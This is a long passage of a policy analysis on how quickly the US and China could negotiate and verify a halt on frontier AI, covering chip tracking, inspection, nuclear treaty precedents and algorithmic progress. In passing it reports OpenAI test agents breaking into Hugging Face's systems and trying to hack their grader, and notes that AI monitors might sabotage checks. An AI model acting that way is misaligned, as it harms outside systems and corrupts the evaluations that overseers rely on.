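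The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better place to start than a group of 22 like-minded countries. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block anything that looked like an international scheme. As announced, the compact does not limit AI development, though its disclosure and independent checks would be useful preparation for a halt if the final text made them specific.

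### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Some weeks before the September summit, Trump asked American companies not to slow down on AI because he wanted to stay ahead of China. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that just before the summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he also told Fox News that week that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Those two statements are compatible if he means that each country should write its own rules, but a halt would need common ones.

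Xi sounds more sympathetic. He has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control, and his foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But none of these remarks is an offer to slow down, and a government can want human control of AI and still want to build better models as fast as possible. Trump may therefore have been right about China's position.

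Each side also has an unflattering theory about why the other is talking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump felt free to approve the discussions because he was confident of being ahead. In views collected by Asia Times (2026) before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and they predicted tighter American controls whatever happened.

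On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. By 1 December China's commerce ministry was describing the rules on chips and remote access as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports.

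This would especially complicate a halt like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because China would have to declare its chips to the United States, which has spent years trying to deny it chips. Some American advocates of coordination still want to keep the export controls, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Beijing may see an offer to coordinate on safety while the controls remain as a request that China stay behind in AI.

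Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks, because they are part of the trade negotiations. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has quarrelled openly with the Commerce Department over chips. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job over a scandal about the company's chips allegedly being diverted to China. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Other analysts expected the talks to continue despite it.

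### Quick talks, small results

Events in 2026 give some support to the hope that warning signs will speed up diplomacy. In January the US and Chinese governments had no official talks on AI. By the end of November they had held a first session and agreed in principle on an incident channel. Trump and Xi had discussed AI at meetings in May, September and November, and planned to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. A scare seems to have helped. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and within a few months governments were discussing that sort of accident.

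The incident channel also resembles an early step in MIRI's plan for a halt. Expanding it to cover notice of large training runs, as MIRI wants, would be real preparation for one.

Pessimists argue that seven years of diplomacy have produced no verified limit on AI development, and that the fastest agreements committed governments to the least. Governments agreed on the incident channel within weeks because they hadn't decided what an incident was. The scare led to a hotline and a voluntary accord but no verified limit, while the president of the country where it happened was asking companies not to slow down. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

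The pessimist is right about the results, but the seven years don't show that a halt takes seven years to negotiate, because no government has proposed one to another. The events of 2026 are very little evidence of how long the bargaining would take. They do suggest that arranging meetings won't be the bottleneck, since the two governments could do that in four months once their leaders asked for it.

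Waits in arms control often ended when a new leader took office or a sitting one changed his mind. Trump's term runs until January 2029, a little over two years from December 2026. If negotiations have to wait for another president, the constant-chance formula gives about a 14% chance that superintelligence arrives before they can begin, assuming a ten-year median, and 52% assuming a two-year median. Negotiations could start sooner if Trump changes his mind, as Reagan did.

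## How long verification would take to build

Under a halt, each government would need to know where the other's AI chips are, how they are being used and what the other's researchers are working on. How long verification would take to set up depends largely on how much each side will let the other see. Human inspectors with wide access could start within months. Tools that could do the same job without exposing secrets are mostly unfinished, and estimates of how long they will take to develop range from one year to many.

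### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to follow than old ones because few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with the processors. Inspectors at a few plants could follow every new chip into a monitored building. *The Closing Window* (2026) also rates this as considerably easier than tracing chips already sold.

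Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI knew which companies owned 15.7 million of them but had matched only 15% of the stock to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is still a lot compared with the more than 100,000 chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026, over four to six months, as the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

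Satellites can help investigators find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could find most sites that draw about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single study of public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government that set out to hide a site might be able to conceal a larger one.

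How closely chips must be tracked depends on the treaty's compute cap. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues' draft forbids in a little over a day. They would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, the cap in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre. A strict cap therefore requires accounting for nearly every chip. A loose cap is much easier to check from outside, but it would let companies train far more capable models.

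*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Governments would declare their data centres and the number of chips in each, inspectors would check a random sample in person, and cameras would show whether any chips were removed. A registry of chip owners and locations could be ready in under a year. Counting the existing chips would be hard work at first because nobody has tracked them centrally, but it would need no new technology.

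### Telling training from ordinary use

The surest way to stop a chip from training a model is to switch it off, and inspectors can confirm that without new tools. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback if every other check fails. But under a halt that left existing models running, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

Simpler rules are easier to verify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, requiring American companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Any training would break that rule, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a training run was too large or too dangerous.

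Scher and Thiergart describe several checks for chips that do a mixture of work. A company could log everything its chips do, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log. The company would also have to show that the logged jobs left too few spare hours for a large training run. Alternatively, inspectors could examine the code for a permitted job once, record how much power the chips drew and how much data they exchanged, and afterwards check only that the measurements still matched. The reruns need a data centre that both sides trust. If inspectors relied on measurements alone, a determined state might disguise one job as another.

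A cruder idea is to throttle the connections between chips. A group of 128, say, would have fast links within the group but only slow links to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to share the work of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which is a reason to doubt that throttling would work. Those models are small by 2026 standards, but the methods are improving quickly.

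The most versatile tool would be a small secure processor, sealed beside each AI chip in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. It could compare what the chip is doing with what its owner has declared, or stop the chip from joining a large cluster, without showing inspectors the owner's code or data.

### Watching research

Research is the hardest activity to check because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

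Scher lists 28 possible checks, many of which depend more on people than on devices, such as whistleblowers, interviews, short-notice searches and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Several have long precedents. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and the nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any site, although no party has ever done so.

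A ban would reduce research even without verification, since most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate assumes that people do the research. By the time an agreement took effect, AI systems might be doing most of it, and they are much easier to copy and hide than human experts. But inspectors could record everything an AI system did without the legal objections that employees would raise.

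### How soon each method could work

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the verification tools would take to develop. They assumed that the cheater would be a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, so a tool that worked only on honest companies wouldn't count as ready.

| Method | Time from a serious start | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could begin at once | Getting permission to enter |
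| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Tracing chips already sold |
| Matching a chip's measurements to those of a permitted job | Under 2 years, plus months or years to make the instruments | Learning how much the measurements vary |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Design, testing and physical access to each chip |
| New chips with built-in security | 2–5 years | Design, testing and replacing the older stock |
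| Inference-only chips, which can run models but not usefully train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Making them useless for training, even with future methods |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years | Ruling out tampering by any of the many suppliers |
| Protection of model weights | Possibly many years | Keeping out the most capable states, including their agents inside companies |

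Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Protecting them is urgent because if a dangerous model's weights leak, inspectors lose the chance to monitor how people use it, however good their tools later become.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division between quick and slow methods in describing six largely independent layers of verification. Three layers use people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A capable state could probably get round those three until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of unsolved problems. Once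 finished, each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the agreement could survive a failure in one. But all six are meant for operations that use thousands of chips for months, and they wouldn't enforce a limit of 16 chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, studied several possible agreements and ways to verify them. They made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics to make their conclusions more robust. Their institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says verification should ideally show each side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could achieve this, but the hardware is less ready than the rest. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime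 for Compute Governance*, who want a "pause button" for large training runs, also single out mechanisms that modify hardware as not ready.

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates two years ago, and the tools are not obviously two years closer to being ready. In the autumn of 2026, Fithian told Nautilus that they were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid. Choussat and Khoja (2026) report in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies were asking the American government to support such work. The estimated lead times start when serious work begins, so waiting does not shorten them.

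### Why a bigger budget doesn't remove the wait

Most steps in building a secure chip depend on the result of the previous one. Engineers design the chip, a factory spends months making the first samples, and specialists then try to break them. If they succeed, the engineers change the design and the factory makes new samples. Mass production can begin only after that. A government with unlimited money could fund several designs at once and hire more specialists, but the specialists would still have to wait for the samples.

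Testing takes longer still for an agreement between rivals. The United States and China would each suspect the other's chips of having hidden weaknesses, so each would want to examine the design and then confirm that the factory had followed it. Open designs that anybody can inspect exist, but Scher and Thiergart note that they are far slower than leading AI chips. They therefore expect an add-on processor to be ready first, because it doesn't have to be fast and so can be simple enough to check.

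New chips then have to replace old ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes for illustration that the world's compute doubles every six months. If every new chip were secure from a certain date, secure chips would provide half of all compute after six months and 94% after two years. The old chips would still exist, though, and if there were still 20 million of them, half of one per cent would be enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra's. Somebody would have to collect, modify or destroy the old stock, and if a halt also stopped chip production, there would be no new chips to replace it.

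### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan that relies on new hardware more heavily than any of these. They call it a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, some of which might run only approved models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that governments would then phase out the older chips, and that the pause could last a decade or more.

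Chips that can't train AI would leave inspectors with much less to judge, because a building full of them would need little watching, whoever owned it and whatever the owner intended. But Scher and Thiergart warned that making such chips robust against a capable state, and against training methods nobody has invented yet, might be extremely difficult or effectively impossible.

An extreme version is already on sale. The Toronto startup Taalas makes chips that each run a single model, whose weights are built permanently into the silicon (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026). But the first chip holds a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*, so the technique is still far from being able to hold a frontier model. Companies have also had little reason to buy a chip that becomes obsolete with its model. Eichengreen and colleagues argue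 in Mint that a pause would remove that problem, because the best approved model would stay the best for years. That is plausible, but most of the demand for the chips would then appear only after governments had agreed to the pause that the chips were supposed to secure.

Fithian acknowledges that inference-only chips would take time to produce, and that governments would have to find, register and monitor existing chips until then. He is optimistic mainly because a cheat who wanted to advance the frontier would need to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to do something else. Imperfect tools might detect cheating on that scale, but they would be much less likely to detect a breach of the strict limits in Scher and colleagues' draft.

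### Inspectors inside the companies

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think governments could verify a slowdown without waiting for any of this technology. Under their proposal, whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read the companies' code, messages, work logs and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record what their employees do on screen and keep logs of their experiments, so much of the evidence exists. The two believe inspectors could enforce even detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. They think whole-lab inspection could support many years of delay, long enough for governments to build better tools.

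If they are right, governments would not have to wait the years listed in the table. Scher and Thiergart accept much of this, since they also say that physical access can often replace the missing technology and that governments could carry out verification for many agreements "even if it is needed very soon". The disagreement is about how much governments would sacrifice to have verification sooner.

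The main drawback of whole-lab inspection is that it would expose AI companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research, spies and hackers. That is partly true, but inspection would give a rival a complete and current view rather than the fragments it gets from leaks. The country in the lead would lose more. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting inspectors' contact with home for a while, since what they learn may be out of date within months or a couple of years. That works when AI is advancing quickly, but during a halt the best methods would stay the best, so inspectors' knowledge would still be valuable if the agreement collapsed.

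But the most the United States could lose by sharing every secret is its lead over the nearest Chinese company, which Scher and colleagues loosely guess is about six months. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would probably accept that loss, but one that mainly wanted to stay ahead, as the American government did in late 2026, would not.

Undeclared sites are a bigger gap, because inspectors inside OpenAI or DeepSeek would learn nothing about a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, then checking further with satellite images and electricity data. This could expose a very large project fairly soon. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, so a frontier-scale project hidden there would take a noticeable share of the national stock. A smaller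 project could go unnoticed among untraced chips. China would also have to supply the records from its own chip factories, and American inspectors would want to visit those factories to check them.

Reciprocal access also raises legal and military problems. American officials generally need a warrant to search a private company that refuses to let them in. Congress wrote a warrant procedure into its law on chemical weapons inspections, and would probably have to do the same for AI. Both governments might also run secret military work on the same chips as commercial models. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if China or the United States refused inspection, its rival could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage or cyberattacks.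 These measures wouldn't show either government that the other had stopped.

The treaty would also need inspectors. Suppose the two countries had 100 large data centres between them and wanted two inspectors on duty at each around the clock. Each post would take about five people to cover, so the data centres would need 1,000 inspectors. One auditor for every 50 of, say, 10,000 frontier researchers would add 200, for a total of 1,200. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the inspectorate would have to be several times the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency's, which has a few hundred inspectors.

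The 1,000 would mostly need to count chips, watch doors and read meters, and governments could train them fairly quickly. The 200 would be harder to find, since they would have to recognise forbidden research in somebody else's code, sometimes in another language. Most people with that skill work for the companies under inspection. Choussat and Khoja would have AI systems read the logs and pass suspicious cases to humans, which would reduce the number of experts needed. But Scher warns that inspectors would then need to know that nobody could trick those systems and that the systems weren't themselves sabotaging the checks.

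### What nuclear inspectors managed

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for a fast start. It entered into force on 1 June 1988, and inspections began on 1 July. The United States had set up its inspection agency only that January, drawing on serving officers and Russian speakers. By the end of August, its teams had checked the declared numbers of missiles at more than a hundred Soviet sites. An AI inspectorate that also drew on existing staff could perhaps begin counting chips within six months, although it would take longer to reach full strength.

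American inspectors were also stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. The sensor planned for the Votkinsk gate, an X-ray machine for large shipments, wasn't working until early 1990. For the first year and a half, the inspectors measured what came out of the gate and looked inside a few missile containers.

Choussat and Khoja propose something similar, with people doing the checking until the equipment arrives. They also mention the inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for two decades. But those warheads had covers that hid their design, and the inspectors didn't read the designers' messages or have to decide whether a piece of research was allowed.

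The nuclear test ban shows what can go wrong when officials rely on technology too early. Experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva on 1 July 1958, and within eight weeks they had agreed on a detection system of about 170 land stations and ten ships. By January 1959, however, data from new underground tests had convinced American scientists that it would be hard to tell small explosions from earthquakes with this system. The finding hardened the dispute over inspections that eventually kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty.

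Scientists kept working on the problem without waiting for a treaty. From 1976 an international group in Geneva designed a way for countries to share seismic data, and later ran three large trials. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the 1990s, they could draw on two decades of this work, which helps explain how they finished in under three years. The monitoring network of more than 300 stations then took over twenty years to build.

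The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, which check that civilian nuclear material isn't used in weapons, also grew slowly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) treats them as a possible guide for AI. The agency opened in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small reactor in Norway. In 1971 it agreed on a standard inspection arrangement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some industrial countries didn't bring theirs into force until 1977. Inspectors concentrated on the material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme during the years they had been visiting its declared sites. The agency didn't adopt a model agreement giving inspectors much wider powers to look for undeclared activity until 1997.

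Much of that delay was political, and the agency wasn't hurrying to meet a deadline. Still, its inspectors got good at checking what they were shown long before they got good at finding what was hidden. Whole-lab inspection would probably develop in the same order, and until inspectors got good at finding hidden projects, a large enough one could cause a halt to fail.

### Paying in access or in time

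Governments can partly choose how much time verification adds to a halt. They could have useful checks within months of agreeing if they were willing to open their companies to each other. If they insisted on protecting their secrets, they would have to wait at least a year or two, and probably longer, for tools they could trust. A sensible agreement would start with human inspectors and replace them with devices as the devices became ready.

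Gan's model gives a rough idea of how long the intrusive stage could last. Compute keeps growing during the modeled pause, so a cheat could catch up faster each month and each side has to monitor the other more closely. The pause holds only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, which is 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. These figures come from assumed values, and the cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Including the damage from exposed secrets would shorten the time that governments would tolerate intrusive inspection.

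Suppose a secure add-on processor would halve the cost. It would have to arrive by about month 19 to keep the pause going. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing it would take one to three years, so engineers who started only when the pause did might well finish too late. With a two-year head start, they would probably finish in time.

Starting early also lets engineering overlap with diplomacy. If talks take three years and building the checks takes another three, the lead time is six years, and the chance of being too late is 34% with a ten-year median. If engineers build the checks during the talks, the lead time is three years and the chance falls to 19%. With a two-year median, it falls from 87.5% to 65%. Governments that had prepared nothing could save nearly as much time through whole-lab inspection, if they let their rivals' inspectors in.

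## What delay does to a later halt

The calculations so far assume that an agreement would take six years to put in place whether governments start now or in three years, but a later start might mean more work. With a ten-year median, the chance of being too late is 34% for a prompt start and 46% after a three-year wait. If the wait also added two years of work, the chance would be 53%. Waiting could also make the job easier, but it would still raise the chance of being too late unless each year of waiting took a full year off the lead time.

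Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their draft agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI capabilities or methods could make it less effective.

### Smaller training runs

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and Thiergart illustrate it with a training run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022. At the threefold yearly rate that led Scher and colleagues to propose restricting research, reaching the same capability in 2024 would take only about 1,000 H100s (10,000 ÷ 9 is 1,111).

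The threefold rate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025, and projected about twentyfold over the following year. The table repeats the calculation for these rates. Its last column shows how long it would be until a run that needs 100,000 chips today needs only 10,000.

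| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Chips needed after two years, starting from 10,000 | Years for a run to shrink from 100,000 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2,500 | 3.3 |
| 3× | Older estimate | 1,111 | 2.1 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 100 | 1.0 |
| 20× | MIRI Technical Governance Team's forecast | 25 | 0.8 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 4 | 0.6 |

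Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models master most benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow a trend for long. Studies of the early, most compute-intensive stage of training estimate gains of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Still, studies with different methods mostly find gains of several times a year, so Scher and Thiergart's example is probably cautious.

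Algorithmic gains would loosen the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft before it took effect. Suppose governments adopted the draft six years after its publication, and algorithms improved threefold a year in the meantime. A training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have needed about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, well over a hundred times what DeepSeek-R1 took. Negotiators would have to lower the cap, and inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters as a result.

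Small developers may gain less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that save more compute the larger the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if developers hadn't also kept adding compute. For example, the transformer, the design used in modern language models, needed about six times less compute than the design it replaced in very small experiments and, if the trend continues, would need more than 20,000 times less in runs of 10²³ operations. But the figure of 20,000 extends a trend from small experiments to runs about a hundred thousand times larger.

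Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. One early model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Shortcuts like this would be very useful to a small secret project, and every year of delay would give it more capable models to copy.

### The size at which enforcement fails

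In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the size of training run below which a given policy stops working. They divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Smaller runs don't fundamentally change the first two jobs, because inspectors can still cut the power to a monitored building or follow a chip from the factory. But when runs become small enough, the search for hidden chips fails. They put the breaking point at roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to conceal the chips. They conclude that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than that.

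Below that size, the search quickly becomes hopeless, since 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

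If a dangerous model needed 100,000 H100s today, the table implies that it would reach the breaking point in about a year at Ho's best guess, or two years at the older rate. Better chips could bring that forward, because the breaking point depends on electricity, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After two years, a 10-megawatt site with the newest chips could do the work of about 25,600 H100s. With these gains and threefold algorithmic progress a year, the run would become too small to find after about a year and a half.

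Nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, so these dates could be very wrong. If it needed a million H100s, governments would have twice as long. Verification could also fail at a higher chip count against a state that worked at concealment, which might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A halt would restrict research and so slow the fall in the compute a dangerous run needs. Until then, the companies with the most money and the best researchers will be working to reduce that compute.

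A cheat could also divide a large run among small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 chips spread over twenty data centres of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much power as 5,500 American homes use. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a determined state could afford it. *The Closing Window* notes that leading AI companies are still publishing better ways to train across many sites. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they can have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the chip limit would bring many more owners under inspection.

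### Chips and models that nobody can recall

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. A Chinese company may run smuggled chips in a large, visible data centre, and a Chinese government that wanted a halt could order the company to declare them. The American government would still have trouble confirming the total, since smugglers don't keep reliable records.

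The stock is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate for three years and smugglers kept their share, the 660,000 would become about 10 million.

Most of the world's AI chips are getting easier to track, however. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, whereas the count used by Koopmanschap and Barten had located only 15% of chips. So the untracked share may be shrinking while the number of untracked chips grows. The number matters more for a halt, because 10,000 hidden chips can do the same work whether they are 1% of the world's stock or 0.01%.

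*The Closing Window* adds that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Starting early could therefore encourage hoarding if it means years of public talk about a treaty while nobody counts chips.

Published models are harder still to recall. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them onto a portable drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, anyone with a few chips will be able to run something close to today's best hacking models by the middle of 2027. Anyone enforcing a halt that began in 2029 would have to deal with every model published before then.

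Keeping a model secret only partly solves this. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and even a company that deleted them all could not prove it to a foreign inspector. *The Closing Window* predicts that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do AI research by itself, governments would have to monitor everyday AI use as well as training, even on very small clusters.

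### What companies and states stand to lose

Delay also gives more people a reason to oppose a halt. *The Closing Window* expects AI companies to grow richer and more influential and to lobby against restraint, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. The public may come to depend on AI. If more countries develop frontier models, more governments will have to agree to stop. But AI could also become less popular as it spreads, particularly if people lose their jobs to it. A halt that let people keep using existing models would spare them most of the immediate disruption.

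Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, thinks the chance to stop has already gone. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, he argues that states won't restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage. He points out that within a year of tighter American chip controls, a Chinese factory was making advanced chips for Huawei phones. If he is right, starting early wouldn't help, because states would never reach an agreement.

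But his example is weak evidence against a halt that both governments wanted, because China was evading a restriction its rival had imposed. He also reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, which the company did by switching them off for everyone. At least one government can evidently act quickly against a leading AI company.

### Three early bans

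A common argument for acting early is that it is easier to ban something before anyone has it. Three treaties that have largely held seem to support this. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, about eighteen months after preparatory talks began. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on the Moon. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

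The Antarctic Treaty and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers weren't as early as they look. Seven countries already claimed parts of Antarctica, and in 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party there. The treaty set the claims aside without settling them. In 1995 a Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled a similar American weapon shortly before it was due to go into production.

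In each case, governments also gave up little that they wanted. Antarctica had almost no military value. Bombs in orbit would have been costlier and less accurate than missiles on the ground, and the Outer Space Treaty restricted neither those missiles nor spy satellites. When the Soviet Union did find a use for orbit, it deployed a missile that could enter orbit but would come down before completing a circuit, and maintained that this was legal. The laser protocol let armies keep lasers for aiming weapons, measuring distances and temporarily dazzling people.

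These three treaties came early and required governments to give up little, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. Other cases separate the two. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, before anyone had a useful bomber. By the time they discussed renewing the ban in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and France, Germany and several other powers refused to sign. The Baruch Plan of 1946 came before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and it failed too. Yet under the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments destroyed thousands of weapons they already had.

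An early start is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, and the size of the sacrifice seems to explain the results better. Timing still matters if the sacrifice grows, as it did between 1899 and 1907. For AI, it has already grown a lot. Nobody has a superintelligence, but governments and companies expect so much from one that a halt looks more like the Baruch Plan than the Antarctic Treaty. The sacrifice would shrink if leaders became convinced that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would no longer want one.

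### What waiting brings

Waiting may produce evidence, such as an accident, that persuades people whom arguments have not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that events since the summer persuaded him to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also tried to hack the system grading them.

Waiting also gives researchers better models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world, and they weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers current models far more useful to study, and believes researchers could greatly reduce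 the danger if they had even one or two more years before models became critically capable.

Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers had less to learn from the models of 2023, but diplomats and engineers could have used the time. Talks that opened in the spring of 2023 and took the median 4.8 years would finish in early 2028, and companies could meanwhile have built all the models he now wants to study. His argument is a reason not to have stopped in 2023, but it has little bearing on whether governments should have started work on an agreement.

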